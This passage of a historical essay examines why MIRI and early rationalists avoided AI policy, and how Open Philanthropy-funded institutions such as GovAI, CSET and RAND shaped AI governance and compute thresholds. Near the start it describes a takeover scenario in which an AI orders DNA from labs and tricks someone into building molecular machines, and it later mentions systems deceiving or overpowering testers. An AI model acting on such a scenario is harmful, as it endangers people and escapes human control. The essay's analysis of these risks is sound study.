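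He also uses a political example of the kind he would shortly advise writers to avoid. To explain how someone could build exactly what they intended and still cause a disaster, he describes the honest, intelligent people who supported communism in the late nineteenth century and expected it to make workers happier. He then imagines programmers who build an AI to implement their favourite political system, whether communist or libertarian. Their mistake is to fix the means in advance, so that the AI can't change course if the system turns out badly. The example is sensible, and it suggests that he wasn't yet following his own rule in 2006.

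### Speed, treaties and arms races

Early rationalists also ignored officials because they expected a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that the first AI with human-like skill at AI research might become superintelligent before researchers and policy-makers could develop safety measures. In the 2006 chapter's example, an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays or tricks someone to get the contents of the vials mixed. This produces primitive molecular machines, which build better ones. Yudkowsky guesses that this might take about a week, and even a legislature that can pass an emergency law in a few days would have to notice the emergency in that time.

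Expecting a fast takeoff is only a reason not to rely on laws passed after the danger is visible. If there will be no time to react, governments have to act beforehand, so the same expectation could have led rationalists to push for early legislation. It kept them out of policy only because they also believed that acting beforehand wouldn't work.

The 2010 introduction gives a reason for that belief. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 for global regulation and restriction of dangerous technologies, including AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues answered that well-designed AI could cure diseases and reduce the danger of nuclear war, and that these benefits, together with AI's competitive advantages, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. Friendly AI was "thus" the institute's primary approach. They were making a judgement about policy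 and giving it as their reason for working on something else. The passage is better evidence of their reasoning than any later recollection, but its analysis is thin, since they discuss the treaty in one sentence and never ask whether it would be harder to enforce than Friendly AI would be to invent.

These documents show less distrust of government in general than one might expect. In 2006 Yudkowsky did worry that regulators wouldn't approve experiments on making humans more intelligent, but he was also wary of large-scale funding from any source. He said that if the Gates Foundation offered ten million dollars for Friendly AI, thousands of scientists would rewrite their grant applications to sound relevant, and that a Manhattan Project-sized effort would at first produce more noise than progress. He wanted the field to have more money, but he wanted it to go to a few gifted people with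 a real interest in the problem. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to ask a legislature for a national programme.

Fear of starting an arms race doesn't fit MIRI's behaviour well. It could have been a good reason not to warn governments, because a government told that superintelligence could dominate the world might conclude that it was worth having. But MIRI had already taken whatever risk there was by holding public conferences and talking to technologists and investors, who were much better placed than officials to act on the idea. According to an account cited by Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, Legg first came across the idea of human-level AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

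The 2010 introduction treats the danger of an arms race as a reason for diplomacy. It warns that the winner would be whichever competitor was "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed", and it lists methods of international cooperation as useful research. This fear, too, was a reason to engage in policy as well as a reason to avoid it, so it probably explains less of the early rationalists' absence than the plan and the doubts about enforcement do.

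### From no standing to friends at the companies

In the 2000s officials would have had little reason to listen to rationalists about AI. In January 2006 Yudkowsky looked for major works on AI as a global risk and found none to cite. He thought AI researchers had made and broken so many promises over fifty years that they had come to treat talk of human-level AI as taboo. In his view, it took courage to discuss human-level AI openly, more to discuss superhuman AI, and still more to discuss the danger from superhuman AI. He knew of exceptions, such as the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which had a passage on the ethics and risks of AI. But if an official had asked AI professors about MIRI's warnings, most would have called them science fiction.

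MIRI was also tiny. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted in 2010 that it was too small to do even the research it thought necessary, and said they hoped to get others started. An organisation that small can publish papers and run a fellowship, but it can't easily maintain an office in Washington for twenty years until the subject becomes respectable. Lack of standing therefore explains the absence of lobbying in this period quite well. It explains less about the later 2010s, when large companies were openly trying to build human-level AI and universities were opening centres to study how to govern it.

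By then rationalists had a new reason to hold back, because many of the people building AI were their friends. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), Scott Alexander wrote that relations between AI safety people and AI companies were about as odd as if oil companies and environmental campaigners considered themselves part of one happy "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties.

Alexander saw a case for the arrangement. The leading companies had founders who at least took the danger seriously, and slowing them down might hand the lead to a less careful company or to China. Safety researchers also needed the companies' cooperation, since a solution to alignment is useless if the people who build the AI won't adopt it. A campaign against the companies could lose that cooperation and still fail to slow anything down. The argument is respectable, but it also suited people whose friends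 and employers would have been the targets, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of its appeal came from its merits and how much from its convenience.

A commenter on LessWrong suggested that AI companies had "co-opted" the more optimistic people who worried about AI and had cowed the pessimists into silence or into talking quietly among themselves. On this account, the pessimists knew they would lose an open fight and were waiting for a better moment. The commenter thought the truth lay somewhere between this and the usual, kinder view that the companies had simply accepted many of the concerns.

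The other person in that exchange, who was starting a doctorate in philosophy, found the idea interesting and said it had never occurred to them. They favoured building the capacity to stop AI, and had assumed that people rarely talked about slowing it down because it was "so clearly unrealistic". They didn't mention any rule against talking about it. Their account is useful evidence of how an ordinary reader explained the silence.

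Friendship with developers can't explain much before 2010, when DeepMind began, and its influence must have been greatest after OpenAI started in 2015 and hired people from the community. Alexander also wrote his essay after the years in question, so it shows how a well-informed member explained the caution afterwards. Friendship is still a strong explanation for the late 2010s, particularly for why people interested in governance avoided asking for anything that would hurt the companies.

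### Rationalists who did study policy

Some rationalists worked on policy questions throughout this period, and MIRI paid for or published part of the work. Carl Shulman presented "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" at a philosophy conference in Spain in July 2009, a few months after LessWrong opened and nine years before GovAI started work at Oxford. The 2010 introduction, which Shulman co-wrote, cited the paper when it recommended research on international cooperation.

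That recommendation was part of a longer list. Yudkowsky and colleagues named four kinds of research worth starting at once. One was "institutional improvements", because they thought society as a whole has to cope with major technological risks. Besides cooperation between countries, they wanted better forecasting, better risk analysis and better ways of combining expert opinions. Under another heading, on copying human brains into computers, they asked social scientists to look into suitable legal frameworks. This is recognisably a programme for AI governance, although Friendly AI came first on the list and they had no staff to carry most of it out.

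In 2013, the same year MIRI cut its outreach, Muehlhauser published a post on its blog that asked how well policy-makers would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He looked for clues in how governments had dealt with earlier dangers, which suggests he thought officials might matter. That year MIRI also issued a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from AGI by Kaj Sotala, a writer well known on LessWrong, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The survey covered regulating AI research, abandoning it, and technical ways of controlling an AI.

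All this counts against the idea that the subject was taboo. People close to the centre of the community wrote about treaties, regulation and relinquishment under their own names, and as far as the record shows they were not penalised for it. But over about five years they produced only one conference paper, a few paragraphs in an introduction, a blog post and a survey, which is roughly what one interested academic might produce. They also mostly studied what governments might do, and did not try to persuade any of them to do it.

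### Was governance a blind spot?

In a 2021 LessWrong post, Andrew Critch, who had co-written one of MIRI's technical papers in 2016, called power dynamics a blind spot, or at least a blurry spot, in how the community saw the world, especially where AI was concerned. He thought rationalists had considered carefully what a single AI would want, but had thought much less about how companies, states and other groups would exert power over one another while building and using AI systems.

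You would expect a blind spot like this after ten years of a norm against politics, but also among people who liked mathematics and had a plan in which the first AI decides everything. Under that plan, interaction between groups stops mattering once the AI starts up. Critch's diagnosis describes the gap well, but we can't tell from it which of the two caused the gap.

Wei Dai has criticised the plan itself, most recently in a 2025 LessWrong post, and says he was already arguing against it in 2004. He maintains that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time, in reply to a common defence of MIRI's record, that it dropped the plan once alignment proved harder than expected. He argues that a small team working fast and in secret can't trust its own checks, however often it repeats them. In cryptography, some systems have turned out to be insecure years after experts published proofs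 of their security, even though the whole field had every incentive to find mistakes. Friendly AI would be a much harder problem, with far fewer people looking for errors.

Dai's political objections bear more directly on policy. He objected that the plan would have put a few people in a position to take control of the world and exposed everyone to a terrible risk without their agreement. When one defender imagined the builders going through a "sane and moral process to work out governance" before they switched the AI on, Dai asked what that process was and whether anyone had written it down. He also thought there had been an alternative, delaying AI and using cloning or embryo selection to produce more people clever enough to solve the problem. Delay would have required the kind of politics that MIRI had dismissed.

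One respondent, who described the reply as about three-quarters sincere and one-quarter devil's advocacy, argued that most of these problems were unavoidable because somebody was going to build superintelligence. A more democratic international laboratory would still have to guess at the right values, and its senior staff would still be able to seize enormous power. The respondent expected such a project to turn out no better than MIRI in 2010, and probably much worse. The respondent also argued that more geniuses would probably speed up both safe and dangerous AI, and that today's geniuses have done more to advance the dangerous kind.

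The defender of the governance process wrote that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone is going to build it anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first and use it to end the danger, for instance by destroying the specialised chips that AI runs on. Dai answered that everyone would start making new chips the next day.

Dai is persuasive about legitimacy, and the respondent's best reply is that every other route had the same defect. That reply depends on believing that nobody could have stopped or slowed the race, which the 2006 chapter also assumed. Both sides of the 2025 argument treat this belief as the point in dispute, and neither traces the neglect of governance to a reluctance to discuss politics.

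### How much is left for the norm?

The norm against partisan argument didn't exist before 2007, so it can't have had any effect until then. From 2007 to about 2013, MIRI's plan and its poor standing would have produced much the same behaviour without the norm. The norm should also hardly have discouraged research on treaties, yet rationalists published very little research on treaties and regulation, and the institute with the most reason to pay for more chose mathematics. A belief that policy would come too late or prove unenforceable explains that pattern better than a dislike of partisan argument does.

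In those years, rationalists had almost nothing to campaign about on AI. No party had a position on superintelligence and no candidate was running on it. So although LessWrong's norm about politics should have had its strongest effect on campaigning, probably no one from the site would have knocked on doors for AI safety even without it.

The norm against politics may have mattered more between about 2014 and 2021. The idea that MIRI would build the first superhuman AI was becoming less believable, companies were making obvious progress, and research centres had begun to hire people to work on governance. A rationalist who still stayed away needed another reason, such as friendship with developers, the old argument that nobody can halt a technology, or habit. The norm may have contributed to that habit. The reader who commented in 2019 said that a careless reading of Yudkowsky's essay had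 put them off politics for years, and there were surely others who never commented.

Those people would have missed out on political skills and contacts that take years to build. Someone who avoided politics altogether in 2012 would not have known by 2020 how a bill gets through a committee, or have known an official well enough to call them. If LessWrong had never discouraged political talk, MIRI would almost certainly still have spent 2013 on mathematics, but the community might have had a few dozen more members who understood how a legislature works by the time legislators became interested in AI.

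## Who built the AI governance field, and what agenda did they set?

Political scientists, former intelligence officials and one very large funder built most of the AI governance field between 2016 and 2023. They worked mainly on how to keep competition between countries and companies from making AI more dangerous, and hardly any of them proposed stopping frontier training. But rationalists also contributed. A former head of MIRI oversaw the field's largest founding grant, and several people close to MIRI helped shape its first research agenda.

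### Dafoe and the Oxford centre

Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, came to AI from political science at Yale, where he studied the causes of peace and how reputation and honour lead countries to fight. According to GovAI, he founded the centre in 2018, after earlier groups at Yale from 2016 and Oxford from 2017. It belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues had been writing about superintelligence for years. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that "almost a dozen" people were working on governance there.

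At an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, Dafoe explained why he thought the subject was urgent. He argued that most wars are fairly small civil wars, but the Second World War caused most of the battle deaths of the previous 70 years, so a research group that wants to save lives should study the rare, enormous wars. He applied the same reasoning to AI. In a survey he had helped to run, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing extinction. Extinction would prevent about 10,000 trillion future lives if a billion people at a time would otherwise have lived on Earth for a billion years. He told the audience not to take such numbers too seriously.

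He then gave a reason why political scientists should care about alignment. He described a conjecture that alignment may not be very hard if developers have time to test the finished system, but may be almost impossible if they don't. If so, a lot depends on whether the leading developer is far enough ahead to take that time, which it isn't in a close race. This view was more hopeful than Yudkowsky's, since extra testing helps less if the system might deceive or overpower its testers.

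Someone in the audience asked why people should build AI at all if it had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Dafoe, the academic who was starting the governance field, answered that AI might also cure Alzheimer's disease, and that stopping AI progress was "politically infeasible" even if the risks outweighed the benefits. He didn't argue for this in the time he had. Yudkowsky, the rationalist who had put his hopes in mathematics, had reached the same conclusion in his 2006 chapter, so both men thought a halt wasn't worth pursuing.

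GovAI left Oxford in 2021, after Dafoe took a senior job at the AI company DeepMind and the university wouldn't let him hold both posts. It is now an independent non-profit led by Ben Garfinkel. It focuses on the security threats posed by general-purpose AI and runs fellowships for people who want to enter the field.

*GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) acknowledges early funding from Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute later organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy had by then given MIRI almost five times as much as GovAI. Some of GovAI's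 early funding may have gone through its parent institute, which would narrow the gap, but Open Philanthropy clearly didn't neglect the rationalists' own organisation in favour of academics at Oxford.

### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out 53 pages of questions for other researchers. He divided the field into the technical landscape (what AI can do and how fast it is improving), AI politics (how firms, governments and publics will compete) and ideal governance (what people would build if they could cooperate). He said he focused on extreme risks because he was writing for people who prioritise them, such as effective altruists.

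Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe. AI could make totalitarian rule almost impossible to overthrow, or it could lead to war between great powers. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values. Competition could also slowly force everyone to sacrifice what they care about to keep up. MIRI worked on only the third of these problems, and Dafoe thought that racing made it worse because safety work takes time and money.

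Much of the agenda therefore concerns races, in which being ahead is worth so much that developers sacrifice safety for speed. Dafoe cited a model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and MIRI's associate Carl Shulman, and asked whether a race is really more dangerous when the leader has only a small margin. He pointed to another model in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart. If a big lead is safer, a government can justify helping its own companies stay ahead, which it would also want to do if it cared only about power.

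Dafoe was pessimistic about international agreement but didn't rule it out. He thought countries are more likely to cooperate if they can agree on what compliance means, verify it quickly, and survive if somebody cheats. On all of these AI looked worse than other technologies. It looked better in that the stakes were high enough to frighten everyone, and relations between China and the West were, he wrote in 2018, fairly cooperative compared with earlier arms races. He went on to describe four possible institutions, from weakest to strongest:

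- An agency that sets safety standards, which he considered feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.
- An agency that also checks whether countries comply and authorises sanctions against those that don't, as the World Trade Organization does.
- An agency with enough power to enforce the rules itself.
- An international body with a monopoly on the dangerous technology, after the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed for nuclear weapons in 1946.

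The last of these would require countries to give up their own most advanced AI projects. Elsewhere Dafoe wrote that safety might require extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. The field's first agenda therefore contained most of the parts of an AI treaty, though mostly as questions for other researchers to answer. He also asked who should build advanced AI and under what controls, which leaves out the possibility that nobody should build it.

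### Georgetown and the $55 million grant

CSET was a much bigger undertaking. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to start it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant. He had run MIRI in 2013, when it cut its public outreach and moved towards mathematics, deciding not to be the kind of institution that CSET became.

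Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. His team included a former senior CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security and a judge who had spent 15 years on the appeals court for the armed forces. Officials in Washington take people like this seriously. A LessWrong regular with no such career could not have got most of these jobs, even if the forum had never discouraged political talk.

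Open Philanthropy funded CSET because it thought that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents and arms races, and that better advice could correct this. It also worried that government regulation of AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might cause harm by drawing attention to the subject. The field's main funder thus wanted better policy advice but not early regulation, and in 2019 it was unlikely to finance a campaign to halt AI.

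Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET put the third grant at $42 million and reported that it brought total funding to over $100 million, enough to sustain the centre through 2025. Open Philanthropy's figures for the three grants add up to $101.9 million. CSET has had other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $3 million in 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, or about 3 per cent of what Open Philanthropy had given.

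Helen Toner's career shows how closely these organisations are connected. She advised policymakers and grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of the Oxford centre, and then joined CSET when it was founded, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*. She has also sat on GovAI's board. She became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, and by July 2026 CSET listed her as executive director. In April 2026 she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee.

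### RAND and the fellowships

RAND, a think tank that has advised the US military since the 1940s, joined the field later. Matheny left CSET for the Biden White House and then became RAND's chief executive. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI, and in May it gave another $10 million to study biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. Brendan Bordelon reported these figures in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in October 2023.

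Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside government. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Politico says Open Philanthropy "effectively created". A 1970 US law allows non-profits to pay the salaries of staff on loan to the government. By October 2023 Horizon had fellows working for three senators whom the majority leader had chosen to lead on AI legislation. It also had fellows at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two congressional committees important to AI rules.

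Remco Zwetsloot, one of Horizon's founders, had compiled a reading list on AI and international security at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. Dafoe singled him out for thanks in the agenda, along with Muehlhauser and Shulman. So within about five years, some of the people who had written the field's research questions were placing staff in the offices that would decide those issues.

The system still works much the same way. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and *Request for Proposals*, its call for AI governance projects due in January 2026, offered grants typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year. Lennart Heim, who specialises in computing power, works at RAND and remains an adjunct fellow of GovAI. According to RAND's *McKenna Fitzgerald*, a RAND resident who handles its external engagement on AI came from an AI policy advocacy group and, before that, from a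 programme that trains technical safety researchers.

### Politico's investigation and the replies

Bordelon argued that this network was pushing Congress towards speculative dangers and away from the harm AI was already doing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called this focus "speculative science fiction". He also thought Congress would pay attention to AI only once, so discussing extinction would take time away from other AI issues.

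Politico's evidence of conflicts of interest was stronger. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune finances Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, Matheny was a trustee with a role in its governance, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said congressional fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest.

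Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Zwetsloot said Horizon pursued no particular policies and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. But Politico had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

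They also disagreed about who would gain from licences for advanced AI, which several people in the network favoured. Raji expected licences to protect the biggest companies, because only they could afford to comply. Levine said the rules would burden only those companies, since smaller ones weren't building anything dangerous enough to need a licence. Both could be right, because a rule that applies only to the largest models places no burden on a small company today but makes it harder for that company to become a large one. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing, arguing that it "looks like picking winners". His opposition fits poorly with the theory that the network was simply doing what the AI companies wanted.

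Fortune (2023) summarised the story as Open Philanthropy "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong for Horizon, since Politico got many of the placements from Horizon's own website. The word better fits Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI in April 2023. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the document wasn't final.

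In the EA Forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, several commenters thought Bordelon had ignored years of published arguments about AI risk. One of them nevertheless called the point about investments, board seats and marriage "a very reasonable thing to say". Another replied that the published arguments were full of jargon and written for readers who already agreed, so it was unsurprising that a journalist had missed them.

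Bordelon showed who paid whom and that some of those paid worked on AI legislation, but not that they changed what a senator would otherwise have done. Several offices told him that their fellows worked under supervision or mostly on other subjects. Both sides agreed that fellows were so welcome because Congress had very few staff who understood the technology.

### What was on the agenda, and what was missing

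GovAI put AI races, standards, international institutions and, later, the governance of computing power on the agenda. CSET's work on China, talent and the supply chain for advanced chips fitted security officials' existing concerns. In May 2023, Dafoe, Garfinkel, Paul Christiano and others described how developers could test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or manipulation, and such tests soon became a standard part of AI policy.

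RAND still puts national power near the centre. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Matan Chorev, who directs its work on global and emerging risks, explains that no emerging power has the combination of chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. He expects the gap between these countries and the great powers to grow. He also says that failure to prepare for AI could be catastrophic for humanity, so he shares some of MIRI's concern. But someone who starts from the position of the United States will usually ask how it can manage the technology safely and stay ahead, and is unlikely to conclude that it should halt development.

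Until 2023, almost no one proposed stopping frontier training, for several reasons that reinforced one another. Dafoe thought a halt was impossible, and Open Philanthropy thought even ordinary regulation might come too early. Before ChatGPT, anyone who urged officials to halt training would also have risked their reputation for good sense, the main thing an institution like CSET had to offer.

Access to the companies was probably another reason. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion relayed a claim by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an AI pause, that many effective altruist institutions wouldn't fund public advocacy for one because they could lose influence with AI companies. The commenter called this "an unhealthy dynamic". The claim is second-hand, and Elmore wanted the funding, but it is consistent with the ties Politico described and the caution Scott Alexander noticed among safety researchers.

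The gap started to close after ChatGPT. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that by October 2023 some new think tanks in Washington, most with links to effective altruism, were asking for limits on the development of advanced models. So this network moved toward restricting AI at about the same time as many rationalists did.

### From research question to law: the compute threshold

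The compute threshold is the clearest example of an idea from these researchers becoming law. In 2018 Dafoe asked how someone might close off AI research or "assets (like compute)", and GovAI later made computing power one of its main subjects. Computing power suits regulators because it is predictable and physical. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips running for weeks or months.

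In July 2023 researchers from GovAI, OpenAI and several other organisations published a proposal for regulating frontier AI, in which they gave 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. President Biden used the same number in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. A direct connection is likely, because Politico reported that December that RAND staff had helped to draft the order. The shared number alone would prove little, since two groups can choose the same round number independently.

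The order required companies to tell the government when they were training a model above the threshold, how they were protecting it, and what their safety tests had found. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a smaller model of this kind might help someone make a pathogen. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days at full capacity, though a month is more realistic because real clusters run well below that.

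President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By then the idea had spread to other governments:

| Rule | Training threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report training, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
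| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect it from theft | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Report serious incidents; the largest developers must publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Similar duties to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

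The American threshold is ten times the European one. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, over the European threshold but only a fifth of the American one. When Biden signed his order, probably no existing model was large enough to fall under its main reporting requirement.

European law also treats the number as a presumption. A company whose model exceeds 10^25 can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model that does pose one. California adds a revenue test, so only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. This partly answers Raji's worry that regulation would crush small competitors.

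Thresholds go out of date, however, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need only about 10^25 after two years. The American rules would no longer cover it, though it would be just as dangerous. Legislators can lower the threshold, but the rules would then cover more companies, and eventually harmless projects. Regulators also can't tell from the number of operations what someone does with a model after training it.

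None of these four rules prohibits training a model. Alstott's plan and the Senate proposals of 2023 would have required a licence, which a government can refuse, but the rules that governments adopted mostly require companies to test, report and publish. Researchers developed the threshold to decide who has to file reports, but people who want a ban have since used it to decide who would have to stop, in Sanders and Casar's bill and in proposals for a treaty.

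### How separate were the rationalists?

Whether rationalists were absent while institutions set the agenda depends on how you classify people like Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI and then spent years directing Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance. Politico described him only as a grantmaker and a member of Anthropic's board, so its readers wouldn't have learned that a former head of MIRI was near the centre of the network it was describing.

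He also left still believing in the danger. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he writes that his own view since 2010 has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly current conditions, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)", though he becomes more agnostic once he takes other people's opinions into account. He thinks he differs from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone can be about technologies that nobody understands yet.

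Dafoe's agenda has rationalist sources too. He thanked Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for comments or related work, and cited Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter on AI risk and his later essay arguing that there will be no clear alarm before human-level AI arrives. He also thanked Katja Grace and cited her 2015 study, published by MIRI, of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried to keep nuclear research secret in the 1930s. So a few rationalists contributed ideas and advice to the field from the start, though they didn't run its institutions.

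That weakens the idea that the rationalists' custom of avoiding politics let outsiders set the agenda. It also makes it doubtful that a few dozen more rationalists in Washington in 2018 would have put a halt to AI development on the agenda. The rationalists closest to policy didn't propose a halt, and Yudkowsky himself had argued that one couldn't work. More rationalists might have led officials to give misaligned AI more weight relative to competition from China, a smaller change that could still have mattered.

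Muehlhauser defends the quiet approach, arguing that most concrete progress on the worst risks has come from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples are the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice, company safety policies and export controls on chips. He is judging the kind of work he paid for, and some of his examples had other causes. American officials, for instance, had reasons unrelated to extinction for keeping advanced chips from China. Still, most of the items on his list exist, and a treaty does not.

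He still wants people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to say so "loudly and repeatedly", because he thinks the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk is now a lack of political will. The institutions he helped fund were good at advising officials who already wanted to act, but had done much less to build support for action among voters or legislators.

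## Why did rationalists turn to policy after 2021?

MIRI's leaders lost confidence in technical alignment about two years before they turned to politics. At first they thought governments were even less likely to solve the problem. They changed their minds in 2023, when the public and politicians reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4 with more concern than MIRI's leaders had expected. By then other rationalists had begun to ask why hardly anyone they knew had seriously considered slowing AI down.

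### Losing hope in alignment

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Yudkowsky was bleaker in late 2021, while debating AI risk with other researchers. "I consider the present gameboard to look incredibly grim," he wrote, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) quotes both statements.

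He saw no political way out either. In a discussion that September, he mentioned having written fiction about a world so well coordinated that it made powerful computers only at one hidden base. He said Earth was never going to do that, so people were left with a technical problem.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was serious. According to Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky claimed that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival by aiming to die with dignity. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On a logarithmic scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for about as much as raising it from 33 to 50 per cent, since both double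 the odds, so small improvements still seem worth making when the situation is nearly hopeless. Ladish accepted the aim of maximising the log odds for the sake of argument but found the talk of dying demotivating.

Yudkowsky still thought that persuading people would achieve little. He wrote in that essay that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In another essay that year, he estimated that five more groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

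A reader commented that a serious attempt at policy had a better than even chance of working. Yudkowsky told him to get a ban on gain-of-function research first. This research makes germs more dangerous in order to study them, and governments were still funding it just after a pandemic. It was a good challenge, since the danger is easy to explain and the research has few powerful defenders. A LessWrong commenter later gave the best answer, pointing out that the United States had cut China off from advanced AI chips, a costly and disruptive measure with no equivalent for germ research. This shows that officials take AI seriously, but they were restraining a rival, and a halt to AI development would require them to restrain their own companies.

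### Grace's complaint

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, thought her friends had dismissed politics too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on 22 December, Grace (2022) roughly summarizes the conversation around her. Some people decide to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, work on it for fifteen years, and give up. Others then suggest trying to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. The first group admits to being arrogant but says it would be delusional to expect to coordinate so many people.

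Her main objection was that people treated enormous difficulty in technical alignment as a reason for enormous effort, but treated difficulty in coordination as a reason to stop thinking. She doubted that slowing AI was much harder than building a machine that could take over the world, making it safe, and finishing before anyone else built an unsafe one. If Yudkowsky had been as easily discouraged about alignment in 2005, she said, there would be no AI safety community. She wasn't sure that anyone should try to slow AI, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

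Grace warned that she was describing only her part of a large community, but others had similar memories. One reader had argued in 2020 that nobody should build such technology until someone proved it safe, and had found little support among rationalists or effective altruists. Andrew Critch said he had been telling people since about 2017 that the public could easily understand the danger, and that people on LessWrong had received the idea badly. Another commenter called this unfair, saying the field of AI governance was founded on the idea that outsiders could understand the risk. Both can be right, since researchers in that field mostly wanted to manage AI development and seldom asked for less of it.

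Grace suggests several motives for the neglect. People hoped advanced AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, disliked feeling like Luddites, or didn't want to obstruct other people's projects. "Slowing down AI" also made them think of sabotage, so they dropped the subject. She agrees with LessWrong user lc that there was a "quasi-taboo" on the subject, and suspects that people worried about seeming uncooperative. She doesn't list the norm about politics, but one commenter came closer by suggesting that many AI safety people were inexperienced and uncomfortable with politics and thought badly of governments.

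### Technologies that people have held back

Many people who rejected a slowdown assumed that nobody can resist a valuable technology for long. Grace lists exceptions, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists working on recombinant DNA organised their own moratorium and then agreed to prohibit certain experiments.

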